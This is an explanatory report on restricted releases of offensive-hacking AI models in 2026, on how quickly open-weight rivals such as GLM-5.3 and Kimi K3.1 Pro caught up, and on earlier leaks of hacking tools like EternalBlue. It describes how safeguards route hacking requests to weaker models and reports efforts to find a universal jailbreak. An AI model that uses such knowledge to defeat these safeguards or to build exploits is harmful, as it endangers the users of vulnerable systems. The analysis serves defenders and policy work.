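# How much time restricting an offensive cyber model gives defenders

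## What a restricted release is and what it is meant to achieve

In a restricted release, a developer gives an AI model only to organisations it has vetted. The American companies Anthropic and OpenAI have released their most capable hacking models this way since April 2026. Both argue that the people who defend computer systems should have such a model before attackers do, so that they can repair weaknesses in widely used software. The advantage is temporary, because other developers are building models with similar skills. Its value therefore depends on how long it lasts and how much repaired software is installed in that time.

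### One flaw, from discovery to repair

OpenBSD is a free operating system known for strong security, and firewalls and other critical equipment run on it. For 27 years its code contained a mistake that let anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine crash it remotely. A vulnerability, or flaw, is a mistake that an attacker can use to break a program's security. An exploit is working code, or a method, that uses the flaw to do something the owner did not allow, in this case crashing the machine. The OpenBSD mistake was a zero-day, meaning that the developers did not know about it and so had no fix for it.

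Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview found the flaw in early 2026, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) report in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that a thousand runs over OpenBSD's code cost under $20,000 in total and also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, though nobody could have known beforehand which run it would be.

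Anthropic reported the flaw to OpenBSD's maintainers and published the details only after they had written a patch, a code change that removes the flaw. In this procedure, called coordinated disclosure, the finder tells the maintainer privately and goes public only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's deadline is 135 days (90 plus 45) after the report.

Each operator of an OpenBSD firewall has to install the patch, and until they do, an attacker can still crash the machine. Publishing the patch also helps attackers, because it shows where the mistake was. Security researchers call a flaw that is known but still unpatched on many machines an N-day.

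Who can use an AI model to find and exploit such flaws depends partly on where the model runs. A developer that keeps a model on its own servers can train it to refuse harmful requests, filter its inputs and outputs, monitor its use and ban accounts. With an open-weight model, anyone can download, run and alter the parameters, which are the numbers that determine the model's behaviour. Users can then remove the refusals, and the developer can no longer monitor or stop them. Once an open-weight model matches a restricted one, the restriction keeps the ability only from people who cannot afford the computers to run the open-weight model.

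### The announcement of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. It instead gave access to members of a new programme, Project Glasswing. The named partners included Amazon Web Services, Apple, Google, Microsoft, Cisco, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also joined. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (Anthropic, 2026) puts the initial total at roughly 50. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in usage credits for the model and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations.

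Carlini and colleagues wrote that the limited release was meant to give defenders time to begin securing the most important systems before similar models became broadly available. Mythos Preview's hacking skill came from general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, not from training specifically to hack, so any developer that makes the same improvements can expect the same result. By 2 June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. That forecast gives Glasswing's members a lead of about 8 to 14 months, counted from the April launch.

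Carlini and colleagues expect powerful models to favour defenders eventually, because defenders can use them to remove flaws before new code ships. But they think attackers could gain more during the transition, and the plan reflects that concern. Their precedent is the fuzzer, a tool that feeds a program huge amounts of random input and checks for crashes. Fuzzers helped attackers when they first came into wide use, but they are now a standard part of how open-source projects protect themselves. This precedent is better evidence that defenders will eventually benefit than that release should be restricted, since the best-known fuzzers were free for anyone to download and defenders still benefited more than attackers. Anthropic's case for restriction requires this transition to be more dangerous than the one fuzzers brought, which depends on how capable the model is.

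### The evidence for the model's ability

Finding a flaw and building an exploit for it are separate skills. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) names the jump in the model's ability to build exploits as one of the primary reasons Anthropic restricted the release.

Carlini and colleagues tested whether Mythos Preview and Anthropic's previous flagship, Claude Opus 4.6, could turn known flaws in Mozilla's Firefox browser into working exploits. Opus 4.6 had found the flaws in the part of Firefox 147 that runs the code in web pages, and Mozilla had patched all of them in the next version. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times and got part of the way in 29 more attempts. These figures count successful attempts, not separate flaws. The test shows a very large gain in building exploits from known flaws,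 but it doesn't measure the ability to find new ones.

Anthropic also has evidence about discovery from regularly running its models on about a thousand open-source projects, with one run from each of about 7,000 points in their code. It grades the worst crash on a scale from one to five, where five means the model has complete control of what the program does next. Opus 4.6 reached level three once and never went higher, while Mythos Preview reached level five on ten fully patched programs. Anthropic engineers without formal security training also asked Mythos Preview one evening to find a way to take over a program remotely, and had a complete working exploit by morning.

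Anthropic's broadest claim was that the model had found thousands of serious flaws. This was harder for outsiders to check at launch, because maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the flaws and the company would not describe the rest. As a partial substitute, Anthropic reported that professional contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of cases. For some of the undisclosed flaws, it also published a cryptographic hash, a kind of fingerprint that reveals nothing about a document but can later prove that its owner had it when the hash was published.

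The AI Security Institute, a British government body, tested Claude Mythos Preview independently. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover, which the institute estimates would take a person 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and was the first model to do so. It averaged 22 steps, against 16 for Opus 4.6. The simulated company had no staff fighting back and no defensive software, and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms. The institute therefore concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access to them, but left open whether it could attack well-defended ones.

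Five weeks after the launch, a newer version of Mythos Preview improved on that result, finishing the same simulation in 6 of 10 attempts (Shah, 2026, *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*). It also solved a second simulation, which imitates an industrial control system, in 3 of 10 attempts. According to The Decoder, no model had passed that simulation before.

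Epoch AI, a research organisation, recounted in a June 2026 review of the public evidence that some sceptics had pointed out that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of hacking benchmarks, and that no catastrophe followed its launch. The objection was reasonable, but OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards against misuse. A quiet few weeks could mean that the danger was exaggerated, that the safeguards held, or that attackers are slow to take up new tools, and the benchmark scores cannot show which explanation is right. The scores do undercut the idea that Anthropic alone had the ability for long, since GPT-5.5 came out in late April, little more than two weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

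### The releases that followed

OpenAI had started vetting security workers before Mythos Preview existed. Its programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, dates from February 2026, as Willison (2026), in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, noted. The main restricted releases after Anthropic's announcement, all in 2026, were these:

- 14 April: OpenAI introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that it had trained to be more permissive about security work. Willison read it as the company's answer to Mythos.
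- 7 May: OpenAI began a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber for defenders of critical infrastructure, according to OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026).
- 9 June: Anthropic released one underlying model under two names. Claude Fable 5, with safeguards, went to the public. Claude Mythos 5, with the cyber safeguards lifted, went to Glasswing's members.
- 1 July: Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were back in service after US export controls had interrupted access, as Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported.
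- 10 August: OpenAI announced GPT-5.6-Cyber for approved defenders in OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026). Days earlier it had delayed another model, Astra, which had reached critical hacking ability in safety tests, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026).
- 5 November: OpenAI presented a model for finding and fixing exploitable flaws in OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Only a small number of approved customers received it at first, as Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported.
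- 9 November: Anthropic released the current pair, again a single model under two names, in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anyone can use Fable 5.2, and organisations apply for Mythos 5.2.

These releases withhold different things. In April the public could not use Mythos Preview in any form. By contrast, OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be much more capable than the public GPT-5.5. Since June Anthropic's restriction has also worked largely through safeguards. Separate AI systems check requests to Fable 5, and when they detect one about hacking, an older and weaker model answers it.

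An attacker who can get past the safeguards doesn't need to wait for a rival developer to catch up. Before the launch, Anthropic paid outsiders to look for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards in all cases, and they found none in more than 1,000 hours of testing. However, the UK institute made progress towards one in a brief trial. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to rule out such methods, and aims to make them so slow and costly that it can catch the people using them before they do widespread damage.

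Access has widened. About 150 organisations in more than 15 countries joined Glasswing in June, many of them in sectors such as power, water and healthcare that the first group had barely covered. Organisations had spent two months lobbying for a place, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In August Anthropic began to offer scans by Mythos 5 without giving customers direct access to the model. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) explains that a customer can have its own code scanned and receive a list of flaws with suggested patches, but cannot instruct the model to write an exploit. In October the company replaced its single vetting scheme with three tiers of access.

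### Lead time, repair time and the difference

In the August announcement, Anthropic said Glasswing had given defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models became generally available or reached malicious actors. This defender lead time runs from when defenders get a capability to when attackers get a comparable one without effective safeguards. The useful part is what remains after subtracting the time defenders need to find a flaw, write the patch and get it installed.

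Suppose, for illustration, that attackers get a comparable model ten months after defenders do, and that a flaw takes five months to go from discovery to an installed patch. A flaw that defenders find in month two is patched in month seven, three months before attackers get their model. A flaw found in month nine stays open until month fourteen, so attackers have four months in which they could use their model to find it too. Only flaws found in the first five months are patched by the time attackers get their model. If repair took ten months, defenders could not patch any of the flaws they found during the lead before attackers caught up, however many they found.

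The calculation is simple only if attackers have to find the flaws themselves, and often they do not. A model's ability and the knowledge of a particular flaw spread in different ways. Ability spreads when another developer trains an equally capable model, or when someone steals or leaks the restricted model or defeats its safeguards. Whoever gains that ability can search any software for flaws. Knowledge of a flaw concerns one mistake in one program. It can spread when a report leaks or another researcher finds the same mistake, and anyone who reads the published patch closely can learn it. A person who knows the flaw can skip the search and needs only enough skill to build the exploit.

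A restricted release slows the spread of offensive cyber capability. It does much less to contain knowledge of individual flaws, which is the job of coordinated disclosure, and it even increases the number of undisclosed flaws that could leak. By early June, Glasswing's partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. Until a patch exists, the finder, the maintainer and often the people who check the reports must keep each flaw secret.

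The spread of knowledge about flaws and the spread of the skill to exploit them also make each other worse. The Firefox test began with flaws that Mozilla had already patched, and Mythos Preview turned them into exploits far more reliably than its predecessor had. If attackers had the same skill, users would have less time to install a patch after its release. The patch for the OpenBSD flaw made knowledge of the flaw available to everyone at a time when almost nobody outside Glasswing could use the model that had found it.

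## How soon other developers' models catch up

Defenders lose their lead if another developer trains an equally capable model and lets anyone download it. This took roughly five to seven months after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, depending on the hacking skill measured. The Chinese company Z.ai published GLM-5.3 after about 143 days, and in Anthropic's own tests it was about as good as Mythos Preview at building browser exploits. Moonshot AI, also Chinese, published Kimi K3.1 Pro after 211 days, and it equalled Mythos Preview's successor in simulated attacks on whole networks. OpenAI caught up sooner, but it kept its models on its own servers with safeguards.

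### Calculating the lag

The catch-up lag is the time between a leading model's release and the release of another model with the same measured ability. To measure it, researchers score many models on the same tasks and find the first closed model (one whose developer keeps the parameters private) that scored at least as high as the newer model. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) defines the lag as D − T, where D is the newer model's release date and T is the date on which that closed model reached its score or higher.

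*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) calculates the lag for Kimi K3.1 Pro. Moonshot published the model's weights (its parameters) on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337 on an index of general ability. The lag was 64 days, counted from the release of Claude Fable 5.1, the first publicly available closed model to reach that score. On 3 December, Raschka put Kimi 93 days behind, because another 29 days had passed without a better open-weight model. Published lags mix these two ways of counting. The first is more relevant to defenders, because their lead ends on the day attackers can download an equally capable model.

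The estimated lag can differ by months depending on which tasks are tested. Z.ai released GLM-5.2, the predecessor of GLM-5.3, in mid-June 2026. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, tests by the security company Semgrep and reporting by The Wall Street Journal put it in roughly the same range as Mythos at finding flaws, which would make the lag about 70 days. But GLM-5.2 was much weaker at building exploits. In the *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it scored 21% on the ExploitBench test, against 57% for Mythos Preview. CAISI judged its overall hacking ability to be similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released 131 days before GLM-5.2. In general ability, CAISI placed GLM-5.2 level with a model from six months earlier, while yaroslavvb, using a different index, estimated the gap at 3.4 months.

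A test also stops separating models once the best of them solve nearly all of it. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, call it a mistake to measure every model on one fixed set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is the product of a particular era. By June, Epoch AI had concluded that Mythos Preview was close to the maximum on CyberGym, which tests whether models can find known flaws. Two months later Z.ai reported CyberGym scores of 84.5% for GLM-5.3 and 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5, but this near-tie is weak evidence that the two were equally good. On ExploitBench, where scores were further from the maximum, Z.ai's own figures were 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Mythos 5 (eWeek, *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*).

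The computing budget also matters, because a model with a larger allowance of tokens (the word fragments it reads and writes) can try more approaches before it has to stop. *Offensive Cybersecurity AI Time Horizons*, by the research group Lyptus, measures hacking ability by how long a human expert would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. This time horizon was 3.1 hours for OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, and it rose to 10.5 hours when the researchers reran the model's failed tasks with 10 million tokens. The horizon of leading models had doubled every 5.7 months since 2024. At that rate, the larger allowance was equivalent to about ten months of progress, which is longer than most measured lags, so a fair test gives both models the same allowance.

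However, attackers can spend as much as they like, and open-weight models are cheaper to run. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), compares the cost of running AISI's 32-step simulated attack once with up to 100 million tokens. A run cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6. The same run cost an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model from another Chinese company. An attacker could run V4-Pro about 70 times for the price of one Opus run. But repetition helps only with tasks the weaker model sometimes completes, and V4-Pro did poorly on the long attack.

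Finally, the measured lag depends on the start and end dates chosen. Mythos Preview was already finding flaws in early 2026, before Anthropic announced it. A lag counted from the day Anthropic finished the model would show how far ahead the company's researchers were, but other defenders could not use the model until Anthropic gave them access. The first members of Project Glasswing got access in April, and the organisations that joined in June had a lead about two months shorter.

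The period could end when a rival finishes training its model, offers it through its own servers, or publishes the weights. For attackers in general, publication of the weights is the most useful end date to measure, because the developer can no longer enforce any safeguards after that. A government with access to a developer's unreleased models would not have to wait for publication.

### Rival closed models

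OpenAI released GPT-5.5 on 23 April 2026, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. AISI counts both models' results among the largest jumps in hacking ability it has seen since it began testing in 2023. It is less clear whether GPT-5.5 had caught up with Anthropic's model.

CAISI tested GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview on two sets of hacking tasks. The first was a set of difficult capture-the-flag challenges, in which the solver breaks into a practice program to retrieve a hidden piece of text. GPT-5.5 solved 70.5% of them and Mythos Preview solved 65.6%, a difference within the margin of error. The second was ExploitBench, which uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs the code in web pages. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the patch that fixes it, and has to build the most powerful exploit it can. It earns credit for each of 16 stages it completes, from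 reaching the faulty code to running code of its own choice. Mythos Preview earned 57.2% of the available credit and GPT-5.5 earned 40.7%.

OpenAI had caught up on puzzles within 16 days but was still well behind at building exploits, the Mythos Preview skill that had most concerned Cheng and colleagues.

A broader comparison by Epoch AI also put Mythos Preview ahead. It used the Cyber ECI, a single score that combines about 15 cyber benchmarks, most of them about building exploits. Mythos Preview was about 7 months ahead of the trend from early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was 2 to 3 months ahead, with an interval of 1 to 5 months. The intervals overlap, so the size of Anthropic's advantage over OpenAI was uncertain.

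The Mythos models' lead didn't last. In June OpenAI upgraded GPT-5.5-Cyber, its model for vetted defenders, and it outperformed even Mythos 5 on key benchmarks, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate* (2026). Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that by October OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a Cyber ECI score of 171, against 165 for Mythos Preview.

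Attackers still did not have free use of this ability. CAISI had switched off the closed models' safeguards to measure their maximum capability, while the public got GPT-5.5 with its safeguards on. OpenAI can also tighten those safeguards or withdraw the model. AISI notes that a developer permanently loses both options by publishing a model's weights.

A second model makes the lead less secure even if it is also closed, because attackers who want to steal a model or defeat its safeguards then need to succeed against only one of two companies. Attackers may also get further with weaker models than the benchmarks suggest. Axios reported that Aisle, which sells AI security software and so has an interest in the comparison, said its own system was outperforming Mythos in several tests. Axios also noted that researchers could already find many of the flaws Mythos was finding without such a model.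 For those flaws, the time other developers need to catch up gives defenders no protection.

### Measurements of open-weight models

In July 2026, AISI published its first estimate of how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones in hacking ability. The leading open-weight models were an estimated 4 to 7 months behind, compared with 6 to 10 months for models released between January and September 2025.

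The lower figure comes from 70 short tasks, each testing a single skill such as finding a flaw, breaking a cipher or working out what a program does without its source code. Every model had five attempts at each task, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. GLM-5.2 did about as well at all four levels of difficulty as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex, both four months older. DeepSeek V4-Pro was comparable to Opus 4.5, which was five months older. AISI repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and 50 million tokens per task, and each open-weight model still matched the same closed ones. The short tasks are a weaker test of the most advanced skills, since only 8 of the 70 require someone with more than ten years' experience.

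The higher figure comes from the 32-step simulated attack, which AISI ran ten times with each model. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11, then stalled and finished about as far along as Opus 4.5, which was released nearly seven months before GLM-5.2. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released seven months before V4-Pro and which was not among the strongest hacking models even then.

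AISI treats this as weaker evidence than the short tasks because it has only a few such simulations. A model that stalls may lack the hacking skill for one particular step or lose track of a long plan, and the step count doesn't show which. The difference would matter to an attacker, since a person can take over the planning. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open-weight models, so the true lag was probably a little shorter than it measured.

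CAISI used different tasks and a different method, and also found that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Opus 4.6. Its statistical model estimates each task's difficulty and each model's ability from the pattern of successes and failures, then puts all models on one scale, where 400 points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Two government testers therefore put the lag at about four months. CAISI still considered GLM-5.2 significantly less capable than the best closed American models of the time. That lag mattered a lot in 2026 because Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had both appeared in those four months.

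Lyptus found a longer lag of 5.7 months for GLM-5, which Z.ai had released in February. In the same study, the length of tasks that models can handle doubles every 5.7 months, so on that trend GLM-5 could handle tasks about half as long as the leading closed models could. When progress is faster, a lag of the same number of months means a larger difference in ability.

Open-weight models also lag in general ability, by broadly similar amounts. *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (Edwards and Emberson, 2026) found an average lag of four months since January 2026. A similar estimate from October 2025 in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* was about three months. Raschka's figures for individual releases since 2024 vary more. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind at release, Moonshot's Kimi K3 95 days and DeepSeek-R1 130 days.

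Evidence is divided on whether hacking skill takes longer to copy than general ability, which would help defenders. CAISI found GLM-5.2 closer to the leading models in hacking than in general ability. Epoch AI estimates a longer lag in hacking, at 6 to 7 months compared with four for general ability, but part of the longer figure comes from how Epoch AI counted.

### From Mythos Preview to GLM-5.3

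Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened its safety controls. Z.ai then published them under a licence that lets anyone use and change the model, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. The release was therefore on about 28 August, 143 days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, including the two-week delay.

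A month later, Anthropic said that models comparable to Mythos Preview had arrived. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 built a working browser exploit in 50 of 410 attempts and Mythos Preview succeeded 56 times, a difference that could easily be due to chance. It also reports that GLM-5.3's safeguards did little to stop someone determined to misuse it.

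Anthropic has reasons to stress the danger of a competitor's open-weight model, so agreement from people with other views is useful. Lambert (2026) argues in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that much of the alarm about such models is exaggerated, but he still treats GLM-5.3 as the model that crossed the threshold Mythos Preview had set. In its own assessment, published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for hacking.

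GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview also scored similarly on ExploitBench. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3, and CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview. Z.ai and CAISI ran the test separately, possibly with different settings, so the three-point gap is only approximate. Researchers at Epoch AI have also used GLM-5.3 to build working exploits for Firefox (Ament, Edelman and colleagues, 2026, *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap*).

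The headline finding of *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, 2026) seems to contradict the 143 days. Epoch AI published the article on 16 October, seven weeks after GLM-5.3's weights came out. GLM-5.3 had a Cyber ECI score of 160. The table shows the closed models with scores near 160, and how many days separate each from the release of GLM-5.3's weights and from the article.

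| Closed model | Cyber ECI score | Announced or released (2026) | Days to GLM-5.3's weights (28 August) | Days to Epoch AI's article (16 October) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 157 | 5 March | 176 | 225 |
| Mythos Preview | 165 | 7 April | 143 | 192 |
| GPT-5.5 | 162 | 23 April | 127 | 176 |

The last column runs from just under six months to just over seven, which fits the reported 6 to 7 months. Epoch AI seems to have counted back from October, much as Raschka did when he put Kimi 93 days behind. If the lag is counted to the release of the weights, the same scores put it at about four to six months. The formula D − T matches GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the first closed model in the table to score 160 or more, which gives a lag of 143 days. Raschka counts only models that the public can use, so his version would start from GPT-5.5 instead, which gives a lag of 127 days.

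GLM-5.3 also scored five points below Mythos Preview, a real difference and as large as the one between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. Mantell and Stewart caution that some of the scores come from only a few tests. Still, the results suggest that by late August GLM-5.3 had caught up at browser exploits but was somewhat behind across a wider range of hacking tasks. The shortest defensible estimate of the catch-up time in this case is therefore 143 days.

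In December AISI compared Kimi K3.1 Pro with Mythos 5, the June successor to Mythos Preview, on three new simulated networks with stronger security than the earlier ones. According to AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the two performed about equally well, and no open-weight model had reached this level before. Neither completed AISI's hardest simulation. Moonshot had published Kimi's weights on 4 November, 148 days after Anthropic released Mythos 5 and 211 days after it announced Mythos Preview. If Mythos 5 is at least as good as Mythos Preview at attacking these more secure networks, open-weight models had caught up with Mythos Preview on them too by early November, and possibly earlier.

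Glasswing's first members therefore had a lead of 143 to 211 days, or 4.7 to 6.9 months. The organisations that joined in June had a lead of at most 87 days in browser exploits and about five months in attacks on whole networks.

In June 2026, Anthropic predicted that many companies would have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, or between December 2026 and June 2027. Only a few had them by early December, so the prediction could still prove right. But the first open-weight match matters more to defenders than the number that follow, and that model, GLM-5.3, arrived less than three months after the prediction.

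A forecast based on the other evidence available at the time would also have given too late a date. Epoch AI had found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend. If open-weight models had followed the same trend with AISI's lag of 4 to 7 months, they would have reached Mythos Preview's level in 11 to 14 months, between March and June 2027. Instead, they also improved abruptly. GLM-5.2 scored 21% on ExploitBench in CAISI's tests, and Z.ai reported 54% for GLM-5.3, which it released about ten weeks later.

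Adding AISI's estimate of 4 to 7 months to the date of the April announcement would have worked much better. That gives a range from 7 August to 7 November, and both GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro fall inside it. In July AISI said its estimate could not predict whether open-weight models would repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had made, but they did. The 148 days between Mythos 5 and Kimi are also within 4 to 7 months. In December AISI concluded that the gap had broadly held. Two cases from one year are not many, but they are a better guide to the next model than the older trend.

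### What could change the lag

Developers can train models directly for hacking. Mythos Preview's skill was a by-product of general improvements, whereas Z.ai trained GLM-5.3 specifically to find flaws by having it practise cyber tasks in controlled environments, according to Axios. A company that does this can catch up in hacking before it matches the leader in general ability, so estimates of its general lag may overstate its lag in hacking.

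Distillation, or training one model on the outputs of another, could also shorten the lag. It lets a follower pick up part of the leader's skill without repeating the work that produced it. A restricted release makes this harder, because only vetted organisations can collect the model's outputs. Safeguards on public models have a similar effect. A weaker model answers the hacking requests that people send to Fable 5, so a competitor who saves the replies learns little about what Fable 5 can do. Restriction may therefore lengthen the lag. For Mythos Preview the effect cannot have been very large, since Z.ai needed less than five months without public access to the model.

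The US government controls exports of the advanced chips that developers use to train large models. In June Pukar Hamal, the chief executive of SecurityPal AI, told Axios that China lacked the chips and the data for a competitive leading model. Z.ai released GLM-5.3 two months later, so the controls in force then had not kept Chinese developers more than a few months behind. The rules have since become stricter. Chinese companies had been using advanced chips in data centres abroad. Since 19 November, data centres that supply them with significant computing power have needed a licence for those chips, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access...* (2026). The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that Moonshot expects the time between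 its major releases to double to a year or more if it loses all access to chips abroad.

Even if Chinese developers stopped publishing models, attackers would still have American ones. Raschka compared the best open-weight models from the two countries on 3 December. In general ability, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind the leading closed models, and Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model, was 177 days behind. By that measure, losing the Chinese models would add about three months to the lag. Chip controls also do nothing about models that are already public.

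Hardware costs delay some attackers further. A Lawfare commentary argues that governments should prepare for a world in which everyone can run a model at the level of Mythos 5 on a desktop computer, and that trying to keep such models from bad actors is futile. That stage is probably still some way off, since GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, far more than an ordinary graphics card can hold, though Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for consumer hardware matched the leading ones within a year or less. But a criminal group can rent servers instead, and at the prices AISI recorded, a long simulated attack with GLM-5.2 cost less than $50.

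A developer can also choose to limit its model's hacking skill, as Moonshot did when it removed material about cyberattacks from Kimi K3.1 Pro's training data to limit misuse. The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026) that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%. The model still kept most of its improvement over the previous Kimi model, which had scored 33%. AISI's December comparison with Mythos 5 used the model Moonshot released after removing the material.

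## How secret hacking tools have leaked, and whether models leak the same way

The lead of 143 to 211 days holds only if attackers could not get Claude Mythos Preview, or the flaws it had found, before other developers caught up. Spy agencies and surveillance companies have tried to keep hacking tools secret for years, but some of the most valuable ones leaked. Employees stole or sold them, a hacker broke into a company that owned some, and one group of spies probably copied a tool from someone else's attack. Anthropic also had trouble restricting Mythos Preview, because outsiders were using it on the day the company announced it.

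Attackers can steal a model's weights, use the model without authorisation, or obtain a list of the unpatched flaws it has found. These leaks differ in how much attackers gain and in whether anyone can undo the damage.

### EternalBlue

EternalBlue is an exploit for a flaw in Microsoft Windows that let an attacker take over a computer across a network. Schneier on Security's *Why the NSA Makes Us More Vulnerable to Cyberattacks* attributes the flaw's discovery, before 2014, to the US government, most likely the National Security Agency (NSA). It cites a Washington Post report that the agency used the exploit for more than five years. Some officials discussed whether the flaw was dangerous enough to tell Microsoft about, according to Techdirt's *NSA Was Concerned About Power Of Windows Exploit* (2017), but the agency kept it secret.

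In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing hacking tools and offered the full collection to the highest bidder. It said the tools came from the Equation Group, security companies' name for a hacking team they link to the NSA. Fortune (2016) reported that NSA officials blamed an employee or contractor for a mistake made about three years earlier during an operation that used the tools. That explanation predates the release of EternalBlue, so it may not explain how that exploit leaked.

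According to Techdirt, the agency disclosed the flaw only when it could no longer prevent publication. Microsoft released a fix on 14 March 2017. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue a month later, on 14 April, according to *Microsoft Addresses Shadow Brokers Exploits* (2017) from CISA, the US government's cyber defence agency. Microsoft's *Protecting customers and evaluating risk* (2017) lists twelve exploits from that release. The company had already fixed the flaws behind nine of them, and the other three did not work on products it still supported.

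WannaCry, a program that locked computers and demanded payment, used EternalBlue to spread on 12 May 2017, 28 days after the tool was published and 59 days after the patch. It hit more than 200,000 computers in at least 100 countries, according to the National Audit Office's *Investigation* (2017). In England it disrupted at least 80 of the 236 health service trusts, and officials estimated that more than 19,000 appointments were lost. The health service's IT body had sent critical alerts in March and April telling organisations to install the patch. Most of the infected health service devices ran Windows 7, which Microsoft still supported, so their owners could have installed the patch but had not. A minority ran Windows XP, which Microsoft no longer supported.

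NotPetya followed on 27 June, 105 days after the fix. It cost three of its victims nearly $1 billion, according to the Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged* (2020), and CyberScoop's *US charges Russian GRU officers for NotPetya, other major hacks* mentions estimates of up to $10 billion worldwide. Patching would have prevented less of this damage, because EternalBlue was not the only way NotPetya spread. CISA's *Petya Ransomware* (2017) explains that its most effective method was usually to steal login details, which let it move from one unpatched machine to patched ones on the same network.

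The NSA's warning gave Microsoft time to release a patch 31 days before the exploit became public. Adobe had no such warning before an exploit for one of its products became public two years earlier.

### Theft, capture and resale

Hacking Team was an Italian company that sold surveillance software to governments. In *Hacking Team*, Tsyrklevich (2015) used the company's leaked emails to work out how it bought exploits. In January 2014 it paid a Russian freelancer $40,000 for an exploit for Adobe Flash, a browser add-on for video and animation. Exclusive rights would have cost about three times as much, so the seller had probably sold the same exploit to others. In April 2015 Adobe fixed a very similar flaw but missed this one.

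On 5 July 2015 a hacker published Hacking Team's files. Patricia (2015), in *Hacking Team 0-day Flash Wave with Exploit Kits*, recorded a rise in attacks on Flash the next day. Adobe released a patch on 8 July, and the attacks began to decline about two days later. They rose again because criminals had started using a second Flash flaw that Adobe had not yet patched. At least six exploit kits, which are ready-made packages for attacking people who visit a website, included the first exploit. SecurityWeek reported that some of the attacks delivered ransomware. Moran and Koehl (2015), in *The Italian Connection*, found that several espionage groups, probably in China, also used the two Flash exploits and shared at least two tools for generating attacks.

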